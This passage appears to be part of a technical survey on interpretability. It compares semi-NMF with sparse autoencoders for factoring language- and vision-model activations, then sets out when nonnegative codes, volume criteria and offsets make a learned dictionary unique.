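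Sparse directions may account for part of the advantage. When Shafran and colleagues kept 1, 5 or 10 percent of the neurons, the scores in layer 23 were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.34, respectively. In all five layers of this test, 1 percent gave the highest average. They also call 1 percent the best setting for detection, but 10 percent had a slightly higher average in four of six layers. They did not test semi-NMF without the sparsity step, or an SAE with equally sparse directions. Either experiment would help separate the effect of sparse directions from that of dropping the encoder.

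### Neurons shared between latents

Since each direction involves few neurons, researchers can count how many neurons two latents share. Shafran and colleagues found latents for the seven days of the week that share a core group of neurons, though each latent also has neurons of its own. The Saturday and Sunday latents share more neurons with each other than with the latents for other days.

They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the core group raised the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying each day's own neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday's by 0.7.

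This intervention provides evidence unavailable from reconstruction. Suppose the direction for each day is $c + e_i$, where $c$ is the core group and $e_i$ is the part specific to day $i$. These seven directions fit the data exactly as well as the eight directions $c$ and $e_1, \dots, e_7$ when $c$ and $e_i$ have the same coefficient. Both factorizations have nonnegative codes. The experiment shows that the core neurons have a general effect of their own, but it does not determine whether "weekday" should count as a separate feature.

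Shafran and colleagues also factor the dictionary itself repeatedly, with 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 directions. In GPT-2 Small, this merged latents for specific days into broader ones, such as "weekend". Trigeorgis and colleagues had earlier built a hierarchy by factoring the codes instead of the dictionary.

Shafran and colleagues tested such hierarchies more widely by comparing the tokens that a broad latent promotes with those that its component latents promote. In Llama, 46 percent of the components' top tokens were among the broad latent's top 50, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen components. The figures for Gemma were 37 percent and zero. They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model's activations and not an artifact of the method. This evidence is weak because the algorithm starts by building each broad direction as a linear combination of narrower ones,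 so some overlap would be expected in any model. Combinations of randomly grouped latents would be a fairer baseline.

### Codes for new inputs

A matrix factorization gives codes only for the columns of $X$. To code a new activation vector with the same dictionary, we solve a nonnegative least-squares problem, which is the sparse coding problem without an offset or a penalty. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds an L1 penalty to this problem, to match the sparse codes it uses when learning the dictionary.

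Solving ordinary least squares and setting negative coefficients to zero does not generally give the best nonnegative code. Take the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the new vector $(2, -1)$. Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients 2.75 and $-1.25$. Setting the negative coefficient to zero leaves $(2.75, 0)$, with a squared error of about 1.56. The best nonnegative code is $(2, 0)$, with a squared error of 1, because the first coefficient no longer has to offset the second.

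An encoder avoids this optimization, which is useful for monitoring a model as it runs, but it produces worse codes because of the amortization gap. Neither approach guarantees that the dictionary suits new data. A semi-NMF fitted to 200 sentences can code any text, but its dictionary may not contain directions for concepts that those sentences lack.

In their detection test, Shafran and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between a token's activation and one direction at a time, without computing codes for the test sentences. This similarity does not subtract what other latents contribute. The test therefore evaluates only the directions, and we do not know how well nonnegative least squares would detect the same concepts.

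### Reconstruction and stability in vision models

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared semi-NMF and convex-NMF with SAEs at a much larger scale. They left out plain NMF because it requires nonnegative activations. They used ImageNet, whose roughly 1.28 million images yield over 250 million activation vectors in a single pass through DINOv2, one of the vision models. They trained both factorizations by gradient descent, with an L1 penalty to control the sparsity of the codes.

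They also introduced the archetypal SAE, which keeps an ordinary encoder but, like convex-NMF, requires every direction to be a weighted average of data points. To keep the number of weights manageable, Fel and colleagues use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centroids, stored as the columns of a matrix $C$, and learn

$$D = CW + \Lambda,$$

where each column of $W$ is nonnegative and sums to one. The strict version sets $\Lambda = 0$. The relaxed version allows a small correction $\Lambda$, which lets it fit the data about as well as an unconstrained SAE.

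The table gives their results for DINOv2, with 2,000 latents and codes that are 90 percent zeros. $R^2$ is the percentage of variance that the reconstruction explains. To measure stability, they trained each method with four random seeds, paired the directions of two runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
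| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9 | 0.54 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 | 5.9 |

These SAEs have no decoder offset, so each one is itself a semi-NMF, and the best semi-NMF at the same sparsity must fit at least as well. The low $R^2$ of semi-NMF therefore comes from the training procedure or the L1 penalty, not from a limit of the model. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain it, since the SAE with an L1 penalty reached 83.9.

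The poor fit also makes the high stability harder to interpret. A factorization that captures only the strongest patterns in the data may recover them in every run, while the weaker patterns needed for a better fit may vary between runs. The directions within each stable dictionary also resemble one another, which makes them easier to pair across runs. For unit-length directions, the average squared cosine with the single axis they share most is one divided by the stable rank, which is 0.19 for semi-NMF and 0.007 for the TopK SAE. A single shared axis could not by itself produce a stability of 0.93, but groups of near-duplicates could contribute. The relaxed archetypal SAE combines a good fit with high stability, though its directions are crowded too.

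Semi-NMF was almost exactly as stable as convex-NMF, so dictionaries can be repeatable without tying their directions to the data. This does not show that nonnegative codes are enough for repeatability, because the SAEs also have them and were much less stable.

Fel and colleagues ran another test with equal dictionary sizes. They made collages of four objects and gave each method one latent for each of the 9 to 20 object types. They scored each method by how accurately its best single latent, at the best threshold, showed whether an object was present. On DINOv2, semi-NMF scored 0.83, the three standard SAEs 0.80 to 0.81, and convex-NMF 0.76. Semi-NMF was also slightly ahead of the standard SAEs on the other three vision models. These scores are less impressive than they look, because if each collage shows four different objects out of 20, a latent that is never active is right 80 percent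 of the time on average.

The strict archetypal SAE scored 0.95. Convex-NMF also restricts its directions to averages of the data, so this restriction alone cannot explain the improvement. The archetypal SAE has an encoder and a different training procedure, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

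## When nonnegative codes determine the dictionary

Fel and colleagues measured agreement between training runs, which does not show that the data determine the dictionary. A proof that only one dictionary fits the data would show this, but plain semi-NMF with two or more latents never has a unique solution. A uniqueness theorem therefore needs a further criterion for choosing among the exact factorizations.

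In the simplest case, the directions are linearly independent, so $m \le d$, and there is no offset. Suppose also that $X = DZ$ exactly and that the rows of $Z$ are linearly independent.

### Mixing matrices that nonnegativity rules out

Let $D'Z'$ be another exact factorization with $m$ latents. The rows of $Z$ and the rows of $Z'$ both span the row space of $X$, so $Z' = AZ$ and $D' = DA^{-1}$ for some invertible mixing matrix $A$. Semi-NMF requires $AZ$ to be nonnegative, so each row $a$ of $A$ must satisfy $a^\top z_j \ge 0$ for every code $z_j$.

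If every latent is active on every input, any matrix close enough to the identity is allowed. But if each latent is active alone on at least one input, only matrices without negative entries are allowed. For example, the code $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes the first column of $A$, which must then be nonnegative, and the same holds for the other columns.

| Mixing matrix | Effect | With signed codes | With nonnegative codes |
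|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the latents | allowed | allowed |
| Positive scaling | changes the units of a latent | allowed | allowed |
| Sign flip | reverses a direction and its coefficients | allowed | forbidden if the latent is ever active |
| Rotation | mixes latents and keeps the length of every code | allowed | forbidden if the codes spread widely enough |
| Shear that adds | replaces $z_1$ with $z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ | allowed | allowed |
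| Shear that subtracts | replaces $z_1$ with $z_1 - \varepsilon z_2$ | allowed | allowed only if $z_1 \ge \varepsilon z_2$ on every input |

With two latents, the codes are points in a quarter-plane. If they all lie between 20 and 70 degrees from the first axis, we can rotate them by up to 20 degrees either way and they stay nonnegative. If some codes lie on each axis, every rotation makes a coefficient negative. The rotation in the first example failed because it turned a code at 45 degrees by 53 degrees, which took it out of the quarter-plane.

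### The shear that always works

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, let

$$z_1' = z_1 + \varepsilon z_2, \qquad d_2' = d_2 - \varepsilon d_1,$$

and leave everything else unchanged. The reconstruction stays the same, because

$$(z_1 + \varepsilon z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 - \varepsilon d_1) = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2.$$

The new coefficients are sums of nonnegative numbers, so they are nonnegative, and semi-NMF allows $d_2'$ to have entries of any sign. Since the directions are independent, $d_2'$ is not a multiple of any original direction, so the change is more than a trivial ambiguity. Semi-NMF with two or more latents is therefore never unique.

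For the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the data vector $(2, 1)$ has the code $(1.25, 1.25)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ changes the second direction to $(-0.4, 0.8)$ and the code to $(2.5, 1.25)$. Zeroing the first coefficient leaves $(0.75, 1)$ with the original dictionary but $(-0.5, 1)$ with the new one. Ablating the first latent therefore has a different effect even though its direction is the same.

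We can apply such a shear to any ordered pair of latents and combine the results. Adding any small nonnegative matrix to the identity gives an allowed mixing matrix. A factorization with a thousand latents therefore still has a million free parameters, although nonnegativity limits their range.

Ordinary NMF can avoid this problem because its dictionary must also be nonnegative. If $d_1$ has a positive entry where $d_2$ has a zero, then $d_2 - \varepsilon d_1$ has a negative entry there, so the shear violates this constraint.

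### Effects on L0, L1 and volume

After the shear, latent 1 is active wherever latent 2 is. L0 therefore rises on every input where latent 2 was active without latent 1. It stays the same if there are no such inputs, which can happen when features occur together.

For L1, we have to weight each coefficient by the length of its direction, since the shear changes the length of $d_2$. If the original directions have length one and the coefficients of latent 2 add up to $S_2$ over the data, the total rises by

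$$S_2\left(\varepsilon + \|d_2 - \varepsilon d_1\| - 1\right).$$

This is positive by the triangle inequality, so L1 always favors the original factorization over the sheared one.

The third measure is the volume $\sqrt{\det(D^\top D)}$. For two directions, it is the area of the parallelogram with those directions as sides. The shear slides one side parallel to the other, so the area does not change. To make volume useful, we have to normalize the codes, for example by requiring each latent's coefficients to sum to one over the data. The shear raises the sum for latent 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$. To restore it to one, we divide the coefficients by $1 + \varepsilon$ and multiply $d_1$ by the same number, which also multiplies the volume by $1 + \varepsilon$.

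Fixing the lengths of the directions instead would not work, because heavily sheared dictionaries would then have the smallest volumes. As $\varepsilon$ grows, $d_2'$ gets closer to pointing opposite to $d_1$, and the volume spanned by the two unit-length directions shrinks to zero.

For a data set built from the two directions above with codes $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the shear with $\varepsilon = 1$ raises the total L0 from 4 to 5, raises the total L1 from 4 to about 5.79, and doubles the normalized volume.

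### The factorization of least volume

Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2018), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use volume to choose among the exact factorizations. In the present notation, they solve

$$\min_{D,\,Z}\ \det(D^\top D) \quad \text{subject to } X = DZ,\ Z \ge 0,\ Z\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The last constraint makes the coefficients of each latent add up to one over the data. It involves no loss of generality, because we can always rescale a latent.

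They prove that the solution is the true factorization, up to trivial ambiguities, if the true dictionary has full column rank and the true codes are *sufficiently scattered*. The dictionary can have entries of any sign, so the theorem covers semi-NMF despite the paper's title.

An older least-volume criterion instead required the coefficients of each input to add up to one. For activation vectors, this would give every token the same total activation. Rescaling the data can enforce the constraint when the dictionary is nonnegative, but not when it has mixed signs. Fu and colleagues change only the sum, taking it over inputs instead of over latents.

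### Sufficiently scattered codes

The definition compares the cone of the codes with a round cone around the vector $(1, \dots, 1)$:

$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{v : v_1 + \dots + v_m \ge \sqrt{m-1}\,\|v\|\right\}.$$

This is the widest round cone around that vector that fits among the nonnegative vectors. The code matrix $Z$ is sufficiently scattered if it meets two conditions:

1. Every vector in $\mathcal{C}$ is a nonnegative combination of codes.
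2. If a nonzero vector $q$ satisfies $q^\top z_j \ge 0$ for every code and $q_1 + \dots + q_m = \|q\|$, then $q$ has only one nonzero entry.

For three latents, we can draw the definition in a plane. Rescaling every nonzero code so that its coefficients add up to one does not affect the cone, and it makes the codes points in an equilateral triangle. A point at a corner has one active latent, a point elsewhere on a side has two, and a point inside has three. The round cone appears as the circle inscribed in the triangle, touching each side at its midpoint.

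The codes span a polygon inside the triangle, and the first condition requires this polygon to contain the circle. The second rules out borderline cases in which an edge of the polygon touches the circle anywhere other than on a side of the triangle. Both conditions hold if there are codes at all three corners, because the polygon is then the whole triangle, but they can also hold if no latent is ever active alone.

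The following matrix is an example:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 & 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its columns are the six orderings of $(3, 1, 0)$. They give two points on each side of the triangle, so the polygon is a hexagon, formed by cutting off the corners where a coordinate exceeds $3/4$. No coordinate exceeds $2/3$ on the circle, so the hexagon contains it. The same calculation with other numbers gives three different outcomes.

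| Codes, in all six orders | Largest coordinate in the hexagon | Sufficiently scattered? | Dictionary of least volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1, 0)$ | 0.75 | yes | the true one |
| $(2, 1, 0)$ | 0.67 | no, borderline | a tie between two |
| $(3, 2, 0)$ | 0.60 | no | a wrong one |

In the last case, replacing every coefficient $z_i$ with $3.75 - 1.25 z_i$ mixes the latents linearly, because every code adds up to 5 and $3.75$ is $0.75$ times that sum. The code $(3, 2, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1.25, 3.75)$, and in every code the strongest latent swaps places with the inactive one. All coefficients stay nonnegative, and each latent keeps its total over the data. The corresponding dictionary fits the data exactly and has 64 percent of the true dictionary's volume. Its codes are multiples of the six orderings of $(3, 1, 0)$, which are sufficiently scattered, so the theorem guarantees that the criterion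 returns this wrong dictionary.

For $(2, 1, 0)$, the replacement is $2 - z_i$, which gives $(0, 1, 2)$. Both dictionaries then have the same volume.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof compares the true factorization with any other factorization that meets the constraints. In outline:

1. The other codes are $AZ$ for some invertible matrix $A$, as before.
2. The coefficients of each latent add up to one in both factorizations. Hence $A\mathbf{1} = AZ\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, so the entries of each row of $A$ add up to one.
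3. Each row $a$ satisfies $a^\top z_j \ge 0$ for every code. By the first condition, $a^\top v \ge 0$ also holds for every $v$ in $\mathcal{C}$, which is possible only if $\|a\| \le a_1 + \dots + a_m = 1$.
4. Hadamard's inequality states that the determinant of a matrix is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, in absolute value. Therefore $|\det A| \le 1$.
5. The new volume is the true volume divided by $|\det A|$, so it cannot be smaller. If the volumes are equal, every row has length one, and the second condition leaves only one nonzero entry per row. The matrix $A$ is then a permutation.

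The argument does not depend on the signs of the entries of $D$. It also covers a shear with a positive off-diagonal entry $\varepsilon$. After normalization, the first row of this shear is $(1, \varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, which has Euclidean norm less than one, so the volume must increase.

Finding the factorization of least volume is a nonconvex problem. Fu and colleagues use the SVD to reduce it to finding an $m$-by-$m$ matrix with the largest determinant under linear constraints. If all rows but one stay fixed, the determinant is linear in the remaining row, so solving two linear programs gives the best choice for that row. The method cycles through the rows but is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

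In simulations with 200 data vectors in 200 dimensions, the method of Fu and colleagues recovered the codes almost to machine precision. The most relevant test used dictionaries of Gaussian random numbers with 5 or 10 latents, and 35 percent of the coefficients were zero. The mean squared error of the normalized codes was below $10^{-17}$, compared with about 0.75 to 0.80 for plain NMF and more than 1 for the older volume criterion. Neither competitor suits data of this kind, so the comparison is little evidence of the new method's advantage. The data also had no noise, and the method was given the number of latents. For noisy data, Fu and colleagues suggest minimizing the reconstruction error plus a multiple of $\det(D^\top D)$, but they do not test this.

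### Checking the condition

In *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, Gillis and Luce (2024) start with an easier test. The round cone $\mathcal{C}$ contains the vectors with a single zero and ones elsewhere. If the codes are sufficiently scattered, each of these vectors must therefore be a nonnegative combination of them, which linear programming can check in polynomial time. In the triangle, this means the polygon contains the midpoints of the three sides.

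Passing this test is not enough. The orderings of $(3, 2, 0)$ pass it, as do the codes $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, whose polygon is the small triangle joining the midpoints, but the circle extends beyond both polygons.

The full check requires solving

$$\max_q\ \|q\| \quad \text{subject to } q_1 + \dots + q_m = 1,\ q^\top z_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j.$$

Codes that pass the easier test are sufficiently scattered if the maximum is 1 and only vectors with a single nonzero entry reach it. Maximizing a convex function over such a region is NP-hard in general. Gillis and Luce give the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver that divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that cannot contain a better solution.

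The exact check was tested on random sparse codes with up to 20 latents. For up to 10 latents, the average time never exceeded 6.3 seconds. With 20 latents, 200 codes and 6 to 12 active latents per code, no run finished within five minutes. An unfinished run still provides some evidence that the condition holds, since the solver has searched for a violation without finding one. But an exact check looks impractical for the thousands of latents in a typical SAE.

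A sufficiently scattered code matrix must also have at least $m - 1$ zeros in every row, so each latent is off on at least that many inputs. With 768 latents and millions of tokens, sparse codes would easily meet this requirement. In the random tests, larger samples of codes passed more often and could pass with more active latents per code. However, the active latents were chosen at random, whereas features in text often occur together, so the results may be too optimistic for language models.

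Gillis and Luce also factored five hyperspectral images into three to seven materials each, using a least-volume criterion with a nonnegative dictionary. The codes for three images were sufficiently scattered. The codes for a fourth, Terrain, passed the easier test but failed the full one. Each check took at most 15 seconds.

These checks use the codes the algorithm returned, because the true codes are unknown. In the $(3, 2, 0)$ example, the returned codes pass even though the true codes fail and the dictionary is wrong. Passing therefore shows that the criterion has a unique solution for the reconstructed data, but that solution could still be wrong.

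### When no rotation is possible

Some training criteria depend on the codes only through their inner products, $Z^\top Z$. Rotating all the codes leaves these inner products unchanged, so such a criterion can determine the codes only if nonnegativity rules out rotations. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study when an orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) can keep every coefficient of $OZ$ nonnegative. They study this for neurons in the brain, whose firing rates cannot be negative.

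If the codes are sufficiently scattered, the only orthogonal matrices $O$ that keep them nonnegative are permutations. Each row of $O$ has length one, so by the first condition its entries sum to at least one. Since $O$ preserves the length of the vector $\mathbf{1}$, the squares of these $m$ row sums add to $m$, so every row sum is one. By the second condition, each row then has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1.

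Their Theorem 2 replaces the round cone with a family of ellipsoids. Let $\bar z$ be the average code, and let $F$ be any positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are $\bar z_1^2, \dots, \bar z_m^2$. The ellipsoid

$$E = \{\bar z + v : v^\top F^{-1} v = 1\}$$

then touches each of the planes on which one latent is off. The theorem states that only permutations keep the codes nonnegative if the convex hull of the codes (the set of all their weighted averages) contains at least one such ellipsoid. As before, a second condition excludes borderline contacts.

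The proof looks for the point of $E$ that a row $o$ of $O$ maps to the lowest value. That value must not be negative, which requires

$$(o^\top \bar z)^2 \ge o^\top F o.$$

Summed over all rows, the left side of this inequality is $\|\bar z\|^2$, because $O$ preserves length. The right side sums to the trace of $F$, which is also $\|\bar z\|^2$. Equality therefore holds for every row, and the second condition again forces each row onto an axis.

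Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, but it is not necessary as stated. The six orderings of $(3, 1, 0)$ are sufficiently scattered, so no rotation other than a permutation keeps them nonnegative. But they all lie in a plane, so their convex hull cannot contain the three-dimensional ellipsoid that the condition requires. The condition would cover this example if it allowed flat ellipsoids.

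In one illustration, two simulated neurons respond to different positions along a line. When the positions are far enough apart, the responses pass the test. When the responses overlap more, a rotation can turn them into two quite different nonnegative responses with the same inner products.

The result does not rule out shears, which change the inner products, so it is useful only when a training criterion has already determined $Z^\top Z$.

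### Volume and the training of sparse autoencoders

The usual SAE loss contains no determinant, but its L1 penalty is related to volume. If we rescale the latents so that each one's coefficients add up to one over the data, the total L1, weighted by the lengths of the directions, is

$$\|d_1\| + \dots + \|d_m\|.$$

The L1 penalty is thus the sum of the edge lengths of the solid whose volume Fu and colleagues minimize. The volume is at most the product of these lengths, so a small penalty implies a small volume. The converse is false, because long edges that are nearly parallel also span a small volume.

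L1 alone can determine the dictionary under a stronger condition on the codes. Suppose that every latent is active alone on at least one input, so that every allowed $A$ is nonnegative. Each original direction is then a nonnegative combination of the new ones, $d_j = \sum_i A_{ij} d_i'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sum_j z_j \|d_j\| \le \sum_j z_j \sum_i A_{ij}\|d_i'\| = \sum_i z_i' \|d_i'\|.$$

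The left side is the L1 norm of the original code, and the right side is that of the new one. Since the directions are independent, these norms have equal totals over the data only for the trivial ambiguities. But this condition is hard to meet for an SAE with dozens of active latents on a typical token.

Sufficiently scattered codes do not guarantee that an L1 penalty recovers the dictionary. Suppose the codes are the six orderings of $(2.1, 1, 0)$ and the dictionary directions are $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. These codes are sufficiently scattered, so the volume criterion recovers the dictionary. However, replacing each coefficient $z_i$ with $(2.1 - z_i)/1.032$ gives another exact factorization, with the wrong dictionary. Its L1 is about 1.4 percent lower than that of the true factorization, although its volume is about 6.6 percent higher, so minimizing L1 would select it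 over the true one. This happens because the first two directions are not at right angles. If all three were, the true dictionary would have a lower L1 than this alternative. Penalties on squared coefficients and weights can also depend on these angles, as in the necessary and sufficient condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive for autoencoders with an offset.

A limit on L0 does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients, but the volume criterion does. If the codes are the six orderings of $(3, 1, 0)$, replacing each $z_i$ with $2.4 - 0.8 z_i$ gives a second exact factorization with a different dictionary, in which $(3, 1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1.6, 2.4)$. Both factorizations use two latents per input, so a TopK loss with $k = 2$ cannot distinguish them. The volume criterion distinguishes them because the second dictionary's volume is 56 percent larger. More varied data can also distinguish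 them. For example, an added input with the code $(1, 1, 0)$ in the first dictionary requires three latents in the second.

The encoder does not prevent mixing in this setting either. When the directions are independent and the fit is exact, a linear encoder followed by ReLU can compute the true codes, and multiplying its weight matrix by $A$ produces the mixed codes. The earlier argument that an encoder usually cannot reproduce a shear applied to latents whose pre-activations are negative when inactive. Here an inactive latent can have a pre-activation of exactly zero, so adding another latent's pre-activation to it gives the right coefficient on every input.

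One could add a volume penalty to the SAE loss for a small dictionary. But researchers normally train overcomplete dictionaries, for which $\det(D^\top D)$ is always zero, so the penalty could not favor one dictionary over another.

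## The offset and the learned origin of the codes

The least-volume theorem assumes that an input with every latent off is the zero vector. A sparse autoencoder instead learns the origin $b$ of its codes. If $b$ is unconstrained, nonnegativity alone no longer rules out any mixing matrix, and the choice of dictionary depends on sparsity or some other penalty.

### Moving the origin

Let $h$ be any fixed vector with one entry per latent. Then

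$$Dz + b = D(z + h) + (b - Dh).$$

Adding $h$ to every code and subtracting $Dh$ from the offset leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Semi-NMF with an offset allows this as long as $z + h$ is nonnegative for every input. If a latent is off on at least one input, its entry of $h$ can be any nonnegative number.

In the earlier example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the offset $(-1, -2)$ rebuild $x = (1, -1)$ from the code $(1.25, 1.25)$. Shifting the code by $h = (1, 1)$ changes it to $(2.25, 2.25)$ and the offset to $(-2.6, -2.8)$. Zeroing the first coefficient gives $(-0.25, -1)$ before the shift and $(-1.25, -1)$ after it, although the directions are the same.

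Sparsity removes this freedom. If a latent is active on every input, we can subtract its smallest coefficient from all its coefficients and add that multiple of its direction to the offset. This lowers L1 on every input and L0 on at least one. So among exact fits with unit-length directions, the one with the lowest L1 has every latent off on at least one input. A ReLU encoder also limits the shift. Adding a positive constant to a latent that is off across a whole region would require it to equal that constant throughout the region, but a single ReLU can be constant across a region only at zero.

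### Nonnegativity without a fixed origin

We can combine a shift with a mixing matrix. For any invertible $A$, the factors

$$Z' = AZ + h\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad D' = DA^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - D'h$$

give the same reconstructions. Whatever negative numbers $AZ$ contains, a large enough $h$ makes $Z'$ nonnegative, because the data set is finite. Rotations, sign flips and every kind of shear are therefore possible again.

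Without a penalty, the offset also makes the fitting problem easy. Principal component analysis gives the best approximation by $m$ directions and an offset. We subtract the mean, take the leading $m$ components, and add a constant to each row of the codes so that its smallest entry is zero. The half-space test no longer matters, because the offset can always move the data to one side of a hyperplane.

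Zhu and colleagues note that we can treat the offset as an extra dictionary column whose coefficient is always 1, which adds a row of ones to the code matrix. A sufficiently scattered matrix with two or more latents must have zeros in every row, so the enlarged matrix is never sufficiently scattered and the least-volume theorem does not apply to it.

### Sign flips for bounded features

Nonnegative codes ruled out sign flips because reversing an active latent's coefficients makes them negative. A free offset removes this obstacle. If the coefficient $s$ of a latent never exceeds $M$, then

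$$s\,d + b = (M - s)(-d) + (b + Md).$$

The new coefficient $M - s$ is nonnegative, the direction has reversed, and the offset now includes the feature at full strength. Each latent can flip independently, so a dictionary of $m$ bounded latents has $2^m$ versions with the same reconstructions.

The two versions behave differently in experiments. Suppose $s$ is 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise. Setting the original coefficient to zero removes "French" from the activation vector, whereas setting the flipped coefficient to zero adds it. The flipped latent is most active on all the texts in other languages.

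If the feature is 1 on 10 percent of inputs, the original latent has an average L0 and L1 of 0.1, and the flipped latent has 0.9 for both, so either penalty selects the original. A TopK autoencoder would also have to use one of its $k$ places for the flipped latent on 90 percent of inputs. If the feature is 1 on 50 percent of inputs, the two latents have equal penalties, and two training runs could return opposite directions. A stability score that pairs directions by cosine similarity would score these as a poor match, even though the latents carry the same information.

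For graded features, the orientation with the lower L1 penalty can have the higher L0 penalty. Flipping a feature lowers L1 if its average coefficient is more than half the maximum, and lowers L0 if the coefficient is at its maximum more often than at zero. Take a feature that is 0 on 30 percent of inputs, 0.9 on 50 percent and 1 on 20 percent. Flipping it lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.35, but raises the share of inputs on which it is active from 70 to 80 percent. Rare, very large values make the difference in L1 between the two orientations larger. If a coefficient averages 0.2 and has a maximum of 10, the flipped coefficient averages 9.8.

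### Affine NMF

Laurberg and Hansen, in *On Affine Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2007), added an offset to ordinary NMF. In the present notation, they minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X - DZ - b\mathbf{1}^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}$$

over nonnegative $D$, $Z$ and $b$, with directions of length one. Writing $\hat X$ for the current reconstruction, they update the codes and offset by

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij}\,\frac{(D^\top X)_{ij}}{(D^\top \hat X)_{ij} + \lambda}, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i\,\frac{(X\mathbf{1})_i}{(\hat X\mathbf{1})_i}.$$

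The second rule is the standard NMF update for a dictionary column whose coefficients are all 1. It raises an entry of the offset when the reconstruction is too small on average in that dimension. A similar rule updates the directions and accounts for their fixed length. Sign flips are impossible in this model because a reversed direction would have negative entries.

Laurberg and Hansen claim that the offset improves uniqueness, and they support this with experiments but no proof. They gave ordinary NMF and sparse NMF one more direction than the affine model so that all three could reach the same rank. They then tested the models on 2,000 points in the plane generated with an offset. The affine model found nearly the right directions, while the other two fitted the data but returned the wrong ones.

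A larger simulation had 100 variables and 10 directions. There, subtracting the smallest value of each variable before running NMF helped, but the affine model was still more accurate. However, every simulated code added up to one. We can then add the same vector $t$ to every direction and subtract it from the offset without changing the data:

$$\sum_j z_j(d_j + t) + (b - t) = \sum_j z_j d_j + b \quad \text{if } \sum_j z_j = 1.$$

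The data therefore did not determine the offset in this test. Any tendency toward one solution had to come from the penalty, which favors short directions, or from the algorithm.

The same is true of the second data set, 256 pictures of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Only the affine model separated the torso from the 16 limb positions, while the other models included the torso in every basis picture. Since exactly one position of each limb appears in every picture, adding the torso to all four positions of one limb would fit the data as well as putting it in the offset. The affine model puts the torso in the offset because the penalty applies to the limbs and not to the offset.

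Laurberg and Hansen also added a university logo to 197 portrait photographs. The logo appeared in about half of the basis pictures with sparse NMF, but only in the offset with the affine model. This is useful when the data really contain a constant component. However, the gain in uniqueness is relative to NMF with an extra, unrestricted direction. Compared with NMF with the same number of directions, the offset adds freedom. Laurberg and Hansen observe that a constant added to the codes is indistinguishable from an offset equal to $D$ times that constant.

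### A necessary and sufficient condition

Dorrell and colleagues determine when a cost on codes and weights recovers the true directions despite a free offset. Let $x = D^* s$, where the columns of $D^*$ are linearly independent and the sources $s$ can have any sign. Their nonnegative affine autoencoder solves

$$\min_{W,\,c,\,D,\,b}\ \langle \|z\|^2 \rangle + \lambda\left(\|W\|_F^2 + \|D\|_F^2\right) \quad \text{subject to } z = Wx + c,\ x = Dz + b,\ z \ge 0,$$

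where the angle brackets denote an average over the data and the constraints hold for every input. Neither bias has a cost. The autoencoder recovers the sources if each latent depends on at most one source and every source has at least one latent.

The condition compares the sources with an ellipsoid built from $\lambda$ and three properties of the data. First subtract the mean from each source to get $\bar s_j$, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its minimum is at least as close to zero as its maximum. This is the orientation that the L2 cost prefers, and L1 would choose it too. Let $\ell_j$ be the distance from the mean to the minimum, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the sources, and $G = D^{*\top}D^*$ the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products of the true directions. Then define

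$$\rho_j = \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{jj} + \ell_j^2 + \lambda (G^{-1})_{jj}}{\lambda G_{jj}}}, \qquad F_{ij} = \lambda \rho_i \rho_j G_{ij} - \lambda (G^{-1})_{ij} - \Sigma_{ij}.$$

The numbers $\rho_j$ come from the best solution that keeps the sources separate, in which latent $j$ equals $(\bar s_j + \ell_j)/\sqrt{\rho_j}$. The matrix $F$ comes from asking whether an extra, mixed latent would pay for itself. Suppose we add a small latent proportional to $w^\top \bar s$ plus the smallest constant that keeps it nonnegative. To leading order, and leaving out a common factor,

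- it lets the decoder use smaller weights, which saves $\lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \rho_i \rho_j G_{ij}$;
- it needs encoder weights, which cost $\lambda w^\top G^{-1} w$;
- its activity costs $w^\top \Sigma w$ plus the square of the constant, $(\min_i w^\top \bar s^{[i]})^2$.

The extra latent brings no saving if

$$\left(\min_i w^\top \bar s^{[i]}\right)^2 \ge w^\top F w.$$

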